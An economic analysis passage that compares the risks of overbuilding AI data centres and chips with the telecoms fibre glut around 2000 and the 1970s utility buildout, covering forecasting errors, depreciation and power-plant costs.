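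The telecoms boom is the closest parallel. Most usage data are private, so AI forecasters, like telecoms forecasters then, have to work from a few companies' growth over short periods, such as the quarter in which Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. Equipment already in place can also become more productive. Companies got more capacity from installed fibre by attaching better optical equipment to it, and better software lets existing chips serve more users. A forecaster who holds output per chip constant is therefore repeating a lesser-known mistake of the telecoms planners, who held capacity per fibre constant.

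Much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried traffic, whereas AI companies are using what they build, and cloud companies in 2026 are selling AI capacity as soon as it is ready, or before. This makes a simple repeat of the fibre glut less likely in the short run. It is weaker evidence about later years, because some of the largest customers are AI developers who pay partly with investors' money. Telecoms companies also had customers that depended on investors, and some carriers swapped capacity with one another and booked the swaps as sales.

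Chips also lose their value much sooner than fibre. If customers arrive three years later than expected, an owner who writes off chips evenly over five years has lost 60% of their value, while an owner who writes off fibre evenly over twenty years has lost 15%. Late demand is therefore much more expensive for AI investors, even if the forecast was right about the eventual size of demand. But surplus chips wouldn't depress the market for as long as surplus fibre did, because owners would retire them. The buildings and grid connections, which make up about a third of a data centre's cost, are more like the spare ducts that telecoms companies buried in the 1990s and later used for better fibre.

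Data centre developers can also correct a mistake faster than the utilities of the 1970s. A site takes one to three years to build instead of ten, although many of the developers' purchase contracts run for longer. The utilities that supply them don't have this advantage, because a gas plant built for a data centre can run for thirty years or more. If the data centre closes after ten, the utility will have to find other buyers for the electricity or try to recover the plant's cost from its existing customers.
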